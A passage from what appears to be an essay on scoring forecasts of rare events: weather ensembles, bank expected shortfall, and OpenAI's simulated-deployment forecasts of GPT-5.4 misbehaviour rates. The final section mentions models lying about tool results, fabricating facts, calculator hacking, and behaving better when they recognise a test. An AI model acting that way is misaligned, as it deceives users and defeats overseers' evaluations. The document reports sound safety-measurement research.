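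Under the fair CRPS, if every member but one matches the outcome exactly, the remaining member can take any value without changing the score. ECMWF's developers worried that the low-precision numbers that speed up training would make this happen more often, so they used a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. By the same arithmetic, the best two-member forecast under this blend gives no chance of exceeding any level that the outcome has less than a 1.25% chance of exceeding. This matters little for everyday weather, but the blend, like the cap on the log reward in the language model experiments, fixes a numerical problem and also removes the incentive to report small risks.

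### Forecasts from models trained on the CRPS

*AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes ECMWF's first model of this kind, also called AIFS-CRPS. Its design largely follows AIFS, an earlier ECMWF model that minimised squared error. The main addition is random noise inside the network, so that each run produces a different forecast. AIFS wind maps lost fine detail between one and ten days ahead, while individual AIFS-CRPS forecasts kept realistic detail throughout.

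Lang and colleagues compared AIFS-CRPS with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble from February to September 2024. AIFS-CRPS scored 5–20% better for most variables in the upper air, though often worse at very high altitudes. Its higher-resolution version forecast rainfall better than ECMWF's ensemble for about the first eight days and worse towards the end of the 15-day range, probably because its ensemble members had become too similar.

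ECMWF began running the model operationally as AIFS ENS on 1 July 2025. It runs alongside the physics-based ensemble and produces 51 forecasts at a time. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% on many measures, including surface temperature. In *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, Lang and Magnusson reported that the largest gains in the upper air were 25%, but found the physics-based ensemble better at forecasting wind speed near the ground.

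Extreme rainfall remained difficult to predict. Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours in April 2025. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but predicted too little rain, especially AIFS ENS. Lang and Magnusson name resolution as a likely cause, since AIFS ENS uses a grid of about 30 km and the physics-based system one of about 9 km. AIFS ENS also produces spurious traces of rain in arid regions. Training with a proper score rewards accurate probabilities, but it can't add detail that the grid is too coarse to represent.

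Google DeepMind also moved from single forecasts to ensembles. Its GenCast model uses diffusion, a method that turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps. DeepMind trained a later model, FGN, directly on the fair CRPS, using two draws at a time. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) found that FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of the targets they tested, by an average of 6.5%. Its forecasts didn't blur and lose fine detail, even 15 days ahead. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks three days ahead were roughly as accurate as GenCast's two days ahead. FGN is also a larger model and combines four separately trained networks, so the change in training score doesn't explain the whole improvement.

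FGN's training score evaluates each place and variable separately, so it doesn't directly penalize errors in how they vary together. In the three-town example, an ensemble could put rain in a third of its forecasts for each town, but make rain in one town independent of rain in the others. Every town's CRPS would be unchanged, but the ensemble would give a 30% chance that all three towns stay dry and a 26% chance that at least two flood, when in fact exactly one will. This would badly mislead an emergency service deciding how many rescue crews to send.

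FGN mostly avoids this error, and Alet and colleagues attribute that to the network's design. A single set of 32 random numbers produces the variation in a forecast of 87 million values, so neighbouring places tend to change together. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's for regional averages and 7.5% better for regional maxima. A developer with a different network might need to score regional averages and maxima directly.

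### The forecaster's dilemma

In April 2026, a test seemed to show that AI models do badly on record-breaking weather, when forecasts matter most. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected every land location and time in 2020 at which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. On these events, the physics-based model HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast and two other AI models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, at almost all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models cannot extrapolate beyond their training data. In its announcement of the results, the Karlsruhe Institute of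 Technology (KIT, 2026) quoted one of them as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

The problem is that the main comparison included only times when a record had occurred. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) had warned that if forecasts are evaluated only after a catastrophe, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday and then asks whether anyone had predicted the high demand.

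Suppose 100 mm of rain floods a town on 10 days out of 1,000, and the other days are dry. A forecaster can identify 20 days that each have a 50% chance of flooding. The forecaster predicts the mean, 50 mm, on those days and 0 mm on the rest.

| Forecaster | Squared error on flood days | Squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 mm | 0 | 9,900 |
| Informed | 2,500 | 50 |
| Always dry | 10,000 | 100 |

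On flood days alone, the forecaster who always predicts disaster has a perfect score, while the informed forecaster is 50 mm too low every time, even though its forecasts are exactly the means that minimize expected squared error. Similarly, a perfect forecast of the average will fall short on days chosen for being extreme, usually by more as the chosen days become more extreme. The pattern Zhang and colleagues found therefore does not by itself show that AI models cannot extrapolate.

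Zhang and colleagues knew of the problem and added other checks. In these, HRES was also better than GraphCast at balancing missed records against false alarms, and it had smaller errors on events that both models forecast as records. These checks are stronger evidence than the main comparison, but they still compare different kinds of forecast. HRES simulates one possible future, which may contain a full-strength heatwave, while GraphCast estimates the average of many possible futures.

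### Fixing the extreme region in advance

The remedy is to decide beforehand which outcomes count as extreme and score every forecast on how it describes that region, whether or not an extreme occurs. For high temperatures, the threshold-weighted CRPS raises every value below a fixed level to that level, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then computes the ordinary CRPS. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a place whose record is 40 °C and a bell-shaped forecast centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table compares that forecast with two made-up alternatives.

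| Forecast | Score if the outcome is 43 °C | Score if the outcome is 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Bell curve around 41 °C | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Certain to stay below 40 °C | 3 | 0 |
| Certain to reach 44 °C | 1 | 4 |

The alarmist forecast of 44 °C does best if the record is broken, but scores very badly if it is not. Because the level of 40 °C was set in advance, the score is still proper. Two forecasts that differ only below 40 °C get the same score, however, so it isn't strictly proper, and evaluators also need the ordinary CRPS.

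Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* Their team includes the lead author of the earlier study of records. They compared HRES with three AI models on the same forecasts for 2022, up to ten days ahead. The third AI model, Aurora, has different developers from the other two. The table shows how the models handled heat records.

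| Model | Observed records missed | Forecast records that did not occur | Records forecast per observed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only observed records, HRES generally scored best and Pangu-Weather worst. When they instead used a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers every case and is consistent for the mean, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and false alarms caused 86% of its error on heat records.

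That score penalizes false alarms more heavily than misses. If a forecast is d degrees below the record and the outcome is d degrees above it, the penalty is d². For the opposite mistake, a false alarm, it is 3d². The ordinary squared error is 4d² in both cases, but the score keeps only the part it assigns to the region above the record. This suits models trained on squared error, but it is a poor match for a health service that would rather issue several false alarms than miss one heatwave.

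Biegert and colleagues also corrected each model's forecasts statistically before scoring them, which removes differences in how readily the models predict extremes. The rankings were then mixed, and the models were similarly informative about records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), an earlier paper that used the same method, generally found the AI models more informative than HRES. Much of the disagreement between earlier studies was therefore about whether to prefer missed records or false alarms.

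### AI ensembles on record-breaking weather

Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids the mismatch between an average and a single simulated future. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with Google's operational versions of GenCast and FGN (the latter called WeatherNext 2). It also includes a statistically corrected version of the ECMWF ensemble, which is closer to what weather services publish. The Brier score measures how well each ensemble predicted, three days ahead, whether a heat record would be broken in 2022.

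| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score over ECMWF's ensemble | Records above every member of the ensemble, up to five days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, statistically corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The corrected ECMWF ensemble matches the AI models in the last column, which counts only observed records. But the ensemble overpredicted records, with only about 0.72 occurring for every one it implied. It ranks below both AI models on the Brier score, which also counts those false alarms.

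Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on a coarser grid and found that all of them beat ECMWF's ensemble on heat and cold records. Two days ahead, their threshold-weighted CRPS was 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, the advantage was 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind, three of the models were 16–19% better two days ahead, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse.

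These results also depend on which data count as the truth. Weather services reconstruct conditions at every location from incomplete observations, and the reconstructions disagree most about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in the ERA5 reconstruction and 795,818 in the data from which HRES starts its forecasts, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles clearly did better when judged against the HRES data, but had no consistent advantage when judged against ERA5. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, a more independent check, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for heat records was 10% better than that of ECMWF's ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead.

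The same label noise affects the comparison with single forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined forecasts for 2020 and found that the AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records in ERA5 when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when measured against its own starting data. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records against either dataset, so the evidence of an AI weakness is stronger for wind than for temperature.

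A better score on rare events can also come mostly from days when the event doesn't happen. For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement in the threshold-weighted CRPS came from cases without a record, where it gave a record a lower probability. When records did occur, its ordinary CRPS was 3% worse than that of ECMWF's ensemble. Fewer false alarms are a benefit, but a hospital preparing for a heatwave may care more about misses.

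A fixed temperature threshold defines which outcomes count, but not how likely an outcome must be before someone should act. Alet and colleagues addressed this with relative economic value, which measures how much a forecast helps a user whose cost of preparing is a given fraction of the loss that preparation would prevent. That fraction is the probability above which the user should prepare. FGN's advantage over GenCast in forecasting where cyclones would pass was especially large when this fraction was low. For heat above the 99.99th percentile of local conditions, the two models were about equally valuable.

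## Bank losses: value at risk and expected shortfall

Banks have a harder scoring problem than weather services, which can score forecasts of extremes fairly once they have fixed the extreme region in advance. Many banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses, and international rules base that calculation on expected shortfall, the average of the worst potential losses. No scoring rule for expected shortfall alone always gives the true value the best expected score, so a score can reward honest reports of it only if the bank also reports at least one other number.

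Value at risk (VaR), the older measure, is a quantile of the loss. A bank's loss stays at or below its 95% VaR with 95% probability. The 95% expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases.

Suppose a loan loses 100 with probability 4% and nothing otherwise. Its 95% VaR is 0, and would still be 0 if the loss were a million. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which the loan loses 100 and 1% in which it loses nothing, so the expected shortfall is 80. Now compare a bank that holds two units of this loan with one that holds one unit each of two independent loans of the same kind.

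| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Two units of one loan | 0 | 160 |
| One unit each of two independent loans | 100 | 103 |

Spreading the money raises VaR, because the chance that at least one loan fails is 7.8%, more than 5%. A bank trying to reduce its VaR would therefore put everything into one loan. Expected shortfall falls when the bank diversifies. *Coherence and elicitability* (Ziegel, 2013) lists two reasons critics preferred expected shortfall: VaR does not reflect the size of extreme losses, and it can rise when a bank diversifies.

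The Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, announced that it was moving from value at risk to expected shortfall to ensure "prudent capture of 'tail risk'" when markets are under stress. According to the FSI's *Revised market risk framework* (2017), a summary from the Bank for International Settlements, weaknesses in the old rules left banks with far too little capital for their trading before the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Minimum capital requirements for market risk*, which replaced the 2016 standard, kept expected shortfall for banks' internal models.

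### The mixture test

Kent Osband showed in 1985 that if two distributions have the same value of an elicitable statistic, every mixture of them has that value too. A mixture draws the outcome from one of the two distributions, chosen at random.

The expected score of a report under a mixture of two distributions is a weighted average of its expected scores under each. If a number t is the best report under both distributions, it is therefore also the best report under the mixture. So if a statistic equals t for both distributions but takes another value for the mixture, no scoring rule can make it the best report in all three cases.

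Variance fails this test. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. But if a fair coin flip determines which of the two occurs, the variance is 0.25.

Expected shortfall fails too. The table shows the average loss over the worst half of cases, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Loss | Median (50% VaR) | Expected shortfall over the worst half |
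|---|---|---|
| 2 for certain | 2 | 2 |
| 1 (75%) or 3 (25%) | 1 | 2 |
| Even mixture of the two | 2 | 2.25 |

In the second row, the worst half is equal parts 3s and 1s, so it averages 2. In the mixture, the loss is 3 with a probability of 12.5%, 2 with 50% and 1 with 37.5%. The 2s replace the 1s in the worst half, so its average rises to 2.25. If a score makes 2 the best report in the first two cases, it also makes 2 the best report for the mixture, so a system trained on it would understate the mixture's shortfall.

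A supervisor might score a bank's reported expected shortfall by its squared error on the days when the loss exceeded the bank's own reported VaR. The bank could then get a penalty of zero by reporting a VaR so high that no loss ever exceeded it.

Ziegel extended the negative result to a family of risk measures that average expected shortfall over several levels. The only elicitable member is the expected loss. Another type of measure, the expectile, is elicitable and consistent with the idea that diversification reduces risk. The 90% expectile is the report that minimizes expected squared error when errors count nine times as much if the report is too low. For a 10% chance of losing 100, it is 50. Expectiles would solve the scoring problem, but they are harder to explain to a bank's board than "the average of the worst 5% of losses".

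### Scoring the two numbers together

Variance is not elicitable on its own, but it can be calculated from the mean of an outcome and the mean of its square, which are both elicitable. Expected shortfall can't be calculated from individually elicitable statistics in this way. However, in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, Fissler and Ziegel (2015) proved that expected shortfall and VaR at the same level are elicitable as a pair, under mild conditions such as a finite average loss and a unique quantile. Their result disproved Frongillo and Kash's conjecture that statistics of this kind could not be part of an elicitable set.

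The mixture test does not rule out the pair, because the distributions in the table no longer have the same pair of values. The certain loss of 2 has the pair (2, 2), while the loss of 1 or 3 has the pair (1, 2), so the test does not require their mixture to have either pair.

Fissler and Ziegel write their score for profits. For losses, let v be the reported VaR, e the reported expected shortfall, y the loss that occurred and β the share of worst cases, such as 5%. First compute

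z = v + max(y − v, 0)/β,

which is the reported VaR plus the amount by which the loss exceeded it, scaled up. In its simplest form, the score is then

−[φ(e) + φ′(e)(z − e)],

where φ is a strictly convex curve that slopes downwards. Apart from a term that does not depend on e, this is Savage's tangent-line score for the mean, with z in place of the outcome. The general form adds any consistent score for the quantile v.

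Raising v by one unit adds 1 to z, but it also subtracts 1/β on days when the loss exceeds v. These effects balance on average when the loss exceeds v with probability β, which happens when v is the true VaR. The average of z is then at its minimum, which equals the true expected shortfall. Since φ slopes downwards, a lower average of z always improves the score, so the bank does best to report its true VaR, whatever it reports for the shortfall. Once it does, the tangent-line score makes the true shortfall the best report for e.

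For losses that are always positive, a common choice is φ(e) = −ln e, which gives the score ln e + z/e − 1. The table applies this score to the mixture above, whose true value at risk is 2 and true expected shortfall is 2.25.

| Reported VaR | Reported expected shortfall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.811 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.818 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.922 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.099 |

The true pair has the best score in the table. Because the joint score ranks pairs of reports, it has a drawback for anyone interested only in expected shortfall. The bank in the third row reports the shortfall exactly, but its VaR is wrong, so it ranks below the bank in the second row, which understates the shortfall.

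Fissler and Ziegel left open which curve φ to use in practice, a choice that can change the ranking of imperfect forecasters.

### Training neural networks on the joint score

A developer can train a neural network to minimise the joint score, but the score changes abruptly at the reported VaR, because a loss counts towards the shortfall only if it exceeds the VaR. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (Asadi and Li, 2026) replaces this condition, in a common form of the score, with a smooth S-shaped curve, so that the training algorithm can compute in which direction to adjust the network.

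Their network takes the last five daily returns of nine large US companies and random noise, and generates possible price paths for the next ten days. They apply a trading strategy to 2,000 such paths, calculate the VaR and expected shortfall of the resulting profits and losses, and score both estimates against what the strategy would actually have earned. Training adjusts the network to improve this score. The data run from 1984 to 2025, with 10% held back for testing.

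The table compares three versions of the network with other methods. Lower scores are better. Losses should exceed a correct 95% VaR 5% of the time.

| Model | Joint score on test data | How often losses exceeded VaR |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a memory for sequences (LSTM) | −3.929 | 6.6% |
| Simpler network, with an encoder | −3.920 | 2.5% |
| Simplest network | −3.922 | 2.1% |
| DCC-GARCH, a standard statistical model | −3.774 | 14.8% |
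| Network without the recent returns | −3.765 | 1.2% |
| Linear regression | −3.760 | 1.5% |

The LSTM did best on both measures. The network in the fifth row was also trained on the joint score but did slightly worse on the test data than DCC-GARCH, so training on the right score was not enough without information about recent market conditions. DCC-GARCH had the best score of the three comparison methods, although losses exceeded its VaR almost three times as often as they should have. The scores have no natural unit, and Asadi and Li give no margins of error for the test results, so it is hard to say how much the gap of 0.155 between the LSTM and DCC-GARCH matters to a bank.

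The networks also learned to estimate risk only for the strategies they were trained on. Asadi and Li searched for the trading strategies on which each network's risk estimates were worst. The score of the encoder network without an LSTM worsened from −3.920 on the usual strategies to −1.349 on these. When they included this search in the training, the same network scored −3.921 on the usual strategies and −3.781 on the worst ones. The LSTM was less sensitive to the change in strategies, but the new training also improved its score on the worst ones, from −3.558 to −3.888. A bank that changes its portfolio often would have good reason to do the extra training.

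In *Deep Neural Expected Shortfall Regression with Tail-Robustness*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoid the joint score, which is neither smooth nor convex. They train one network to estimate the quantile, using the quantile score. They then use its estimates to calculate z for each observation, up to a constant factor, and train a second network to predict that value under squared error. Errors in the quantile estimates have little effect, because the average of z changes very little near the true VaR. For a loss with an exponential distribution, a 95% VaR that is 10% too high raises the average of z by only about 1%.

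With squared error, a few enormous losses can dominate the training, because at β = 5% every unit of loss beyond VaR adds 20 to z. Yu and colleagues therefore also use the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors but grows linearly for large ones. This makes the network more stable but moves the best report away from the mean towards the median. Because z has a long upper tail, the network would then understate the shortfall. To reduce this bias, Yu and colleagues raise the error size at which the Huber loss stops being squared as the amount of data grows. They apply the method to the effect of El Niño on extreme rainfall in the United States.

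In *Deep Quantile and Deep Composite Model Regression*, Fissler, Merz and Wüthrich (2021) prefer to train one network on a joint score for a quantile of insurance claims, the average claim below it and the average claim above it. To keep these in the correct order, the network estimates the lowest number first and adds a positive amount to get each of the next two. Fissler and colleagues argue that training in two steps becomes problematic when the estimates share parameters, and they report that their training was stable. Yu and colleagues use separate networks, so this objection applies less to their method.

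### Testing one model and ranking two

To back-test a risk model, a bank or supervisor compares the model's past estimates with the losses that followed. Ziegel wrote that expected shortfall is difficult to back-test, perhaps partly because it is not elicitable. Some researchers went further and held that a good risk measure should be elicitable. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, traces this view to the need to compare different ways of estimating risk.

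But checking whether one model's estimates are right does not require a score. Suppose a bank reports a 95% VaR of 10 and an expected shortfall of 14 on each of 1,000 days. If both numbers are right, losses should exceed 10 on about 50 days and average about 14 on those days. If they average 20 instead, the bank has understated its expected shortfall. Ziegel notes that tests of expected shortfall existed in 2000, long before Fissler and Ziegel's result, but that they cannot be used to rank competing methods directly.

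A made-up example shows why. Half of all days are calm, with exponentially distributed losses that average 1, and half are turbulent, with losses that average 3. An informed bank knows which kind of day is coming. An uninformed bank reports the same correct long-run figures every day. Both banks are scored with the logarithmic version above.

| Bank | Reported VaR | Reported expected shortfall | Days with loss above VaR | Average loss on those days | Joint score |
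|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3.0 on calm days, 9.0 on turbulent ones | 4.0 on calm days, 12.0 on turbulent ones | 5% | 8.0 | 1.93 |
| Uninformed | 6.9 | 9.9 | 5% | 9.9 | 2.29 |

Both banks pass the simple test. The informed bank's losses exceed its VaR equally often on both kinds of day, so the average loss of 8.0 matches the average of its two shortfall estimates. The uninformed bank is like a forecaster who always gives the base rate and is perfectly calibrated. A more demanding test could detect the problem, because the uninformed bank's losses exceed its VaR on 9.9% of turbulent days and 0.1% of calm ones. But that test would only show that something is wrong, not which of two imperfect banks is better. The joint score can rank them, and it puts the informed bank first.

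Non-elicitability therefore doesn't prevent a supervisor from back-testing one bank's model. It does matter to someone choosing between models by their expected shortfall alone, or to a developer who wants a training target. The joint score works for both purposes if the model also reports VaR. Acerbi and Székely had already proposed such a score in 2014, although it works only if the expected shortfall is within a certain multiple of VaR. Fissler and Ziegel pointed out that Acerbi and Székely's argument showed only that the true pair of values scores better than nearby pairs, and they supplied the rest of the proof.

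The joint score can also compare models that were trained in other ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Neural Score-Driven Volatility and Risk Forecasting* to compare models for eight national stock indices. They trained their neural model to estimate the whole distribution of returns, then calculated VaR and expected shortfall from that distribution. The model was competitive with two standard statistical models overall and did particularly well in the first half of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted markets.

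### How heavy is the tail?

VaR and expected shortfall describe losses at a fixed level, such as the worst 5% or 1%. Risk managers also want to know how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. For many kinds of loss, the chance of exceeding a large amount falls roughly as a power of that amount. A lower power means a heavier tail. A loss ten times as large is 100 times rarer if the power is 2, and 1,000 times rarer if the power is 3.

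Brehmer and Strokorb prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no score can elicit this power. The power still passes the mixture test, because a mixture of two distributions with the same power also has that power. So the test can rule a statistic out, but passing it doesn't prove that the statistic is elicitable.

The proof uses a light-tailed distribution and a heavy-tailed one. If even a tiny share of losses comes from the heavy-tailed distribution, it determines the mixture's power, because almost all sufficiently large losses come from it. The correct report therefore jumps from the light-tailed distribution's power to the heavy-tailed one's as soon as the share is above zero. But each report's expected score changes gradually with the share, so when the share is close enough to zero, the light-tailed distribution's power still has the better expected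 score, although it is wrong. The same argument applies to the worst possible loss.

Reporting more numbers does not help here, although it did for expected shortfall. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite set of well-behaved elicitable statistics determines the power. Reporting the whole distribution does not help either. Suppose the true distribution is light-tailed and a forecaster wrongly mixes in a share λ of a heavy-tailed one. Under any proper score, the expected penalty is at most λ/(1 − λ) times a constant independent of λ, so it approaches zero as λ does.

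The same algebra applies to the more dangerous mistake, in which a share λ of losses comes from the heavy-tailed distribution but the forecaster ignores it. The expected penalty is at most λ times what it would be if all losses came from that distribution and the forecaster still ignored it. Both limits assume that the expected scores are finite. Under the log score, the expected penalty for ignoring a heavy tail can be infinite, but an evaluator would see a large penalty only after an enormous loss.

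Supervisors can still score VaR and expected shortfall at the 99% level, because losses beyond a correct 99% VaR occur on about one day in 100. A good score at that level is only weak evidence that a bank's estimates of losses a thousand times rarer are accurate. Those estimates depend on an assumption about the shape of the tail, which the bank has to defend with evidence about how its losses arise.

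## OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave

AI developers have begun to forecast harms that are much rarer than the trading losses banks back-test. Before it releases a model, OpenAI estimates how often the model's replies will break a content policy or mislead the user. For most kinds of misbehaviour, it estimates fewer than 50 replies in 100,000. In June 2026 the company published a test of these forecasts using two scores. The typical forecast was off by a factor of only 1.5 on one score, but on the other, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

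### Replaying old conversations with an unreleased model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new model will misbehave using a method they call deployment simulation. They take real conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades these replies for misbehaviour. The forecast for each category of misbehaviour is the share of replies that the grader puts in it. After release, the same grader checks replies from real use, so both the forecast and the outcome include its errors.

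The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts and chats with file attachments. For GPT-5.4, they tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate speech or praise for extremism, and the other nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's result.

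A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, which would make the forecast too low. Using real conversations helps because a model is unlikely to mistake them for a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, it classified 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for conventional tests.

The team preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, recording its forecasts, hypotheses and statistical tests before looking at the outcomes. It hypothesized that the simulation would forecast better than repeating GPT-5.2's rates, and that it would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Models fail that test far more often than they misbehave in ordinary use, so the researchers converted its failure rates into forecasts using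 a line fitted, for each category, to three earlier models' results.

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour more often than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The researchers assumed that their automated audit would catch any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new behaviours to find. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour.

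### Multiplicative error and the binomial log score

For the headline results, the researchers used the multiplicative error:

the larger of (forecast ÷ outcome) and (outcome ÷ forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For example, if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5.

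The preregistered tests of the first two hypotheses used the binomial log score. If K of N replies are bad and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N.

This score is the average log score of a forecaster who gives every reply the same probability p of being bad. It is strictly proper, so the best forecast is the true rate.

Williams and colleagues say that they care more about large multiplicative misses than about absolute differences in frequency, but that the multiplicative error does not suit statistical tests. When events are rare, chance alone can produce large multiplicative errors. Suppose the true rate is 1 per 100,000 and an evaluator checks 200,000 replies, about as many as the study had for GPT-5.2. The evaluator would expect two bad replies but could easily see none, one or four. Even a perfect forecast would have a multiplicative error of 2 or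 more about 55% of the time. The log score allows for this chance variation, because a count of zero is not very surprising if the forecast implies only two cases.

Both scores break down at zero. If a simulation finds no cases and the team forecasts 0, a single case after release makes both the multiplicative error and the log score infinite. The researchers therefore add half a case to the count and one reply to the total:

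smoothed rate = (K + ½) / (N + 1).

With no cases in 200,000 replies, Jeffreys smoothing gives a forecast of 0.25 per 100,000. It changes only the forecast, so the log score still fully penalizes every forecast that is too low. By contrast, the caps on log rewards for language models removed the penalty for understating small risks.

Smoothing can also create errors. To calculate multiplicative errors, the researchers smoothed the outcomes as well as the forecasts. If there were no cases in 200,000 simulated replies and none in 700,000 real ones, the smoothed rates would be 0.25 and 0.07 per 100,000. The forecast would be off by a factor of 3.5 even though neither sample contained a case. The preregistered tests avoid this by using the raw counts for the outcomes.

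### Why common categories dominate the log score

When misbehaviour is rare, a forecast of x for a true rate of r raises the expected log score above the best possible value by approximately

r ln(r/x) − r + x.

The background section gave this formula as an example from Savage's family of scores for the mean. If r and x both become 100 times as large, so does the penalty. The table shows two forecasts, each half the true rate.

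| True rate per 100,000 | Forecast per 100,000 | Multiplicative error | Extra log score per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.0000019 |
| 100 | 50 | 2 | 0.00019 |

If an evaluator averages over categories, the common category counts 100 times as much as the rare one under the log score, but the two count equally under the multiplicative error.

For GPT-5.4, the Challenging Prompts method forecast 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 11.4, about 16 times as high. For sexual content it forecast 53.9, and the actual rate was 110.2, about twice as high. The two misses added almost the same amount to the log score because sexual content was about ten times as common as non-violent wrongdoing.

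These weights make statistical sense, since a category with hundreds of cases gives much more evidence about forecasting skill than one with three, but they are unrelated to harm. In the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates, the eleven harmful-content categories, which include extremism and sexual content involving minors, account for only about 7% of the sum of the absolute differences in log score. Three other categories (lying about tools, stating fabricated facts and calculator hacking) account for 81%.

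### What the scores showed for GPT-5.4

The table compares the simulation's forecasts with forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates. It uses the rates Williams and colleagues published for each category. Lower is better in every row except the first.

| Measure over the 20 categories | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with the better forecast | 11 | 9 |
| Median multiplicative error | 1.47 | 1.53 |
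| Average multiplicative error | 2.60 | 2.05 |
| Largest multiplicative error | 21 | 5.1 |
| Average log score above the best possible, per 100,000 replies | 11.7 | 8.5 |

The simulation scores slightly better on the first two measures and worse on the rest. The preregistered test compared the average difference in log score across the 20 categories with the averages produced by flipping the signs of the categories' differences in every possible combination. About 66% of those combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the real data did (p = 0.66), so the test does not support the first hypothesis.

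OpenAI reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 pairs of category and release. Most of that correlation reflects large differences between categories that persist from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's predictions and GPT-5.2's rates each had a correlation of about 0.87 with the actual rates.

The simulation had a smaller error than repeating the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasises the first group in its announcement because large changes matter most for safety. But choosing categories by what happened afterwards creates a version of the forecaster's dilemma. By definition, repeating the old rate has an error of at least 1.5 in every category in that group and below 1.5 in every other category.

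A fairer comparison would choose the categories in advance, using only the forecasts. The simulation's forecast differed from GPT-5.2's rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. It was closer to the outcome than GPT-5.2's rate in four of them and further away in the other four. Eight categories are too few to show which method predicts better, but these results give a developer little reason to trust the simulation over the old rate when the two disagree.

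There is better evidence that simulation beats Challenging Prompts. Both methods predicted whether the rates of nine categories of harmful content would rise or fall between consecutive releases. Across three pairs of releases, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts in those cases were for extremism. Every model had a perfect test score in that category, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong.

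### Corrections after the outcomes were known

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after GPT-5.4's release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. When they analysed the results, they found and corrected two mistakes in the numbers for the rival methods.

| Analysis | Better than GPT-5.2's rates | p | Better than Challenging Prompts | p |
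|---|---|---|---|---|
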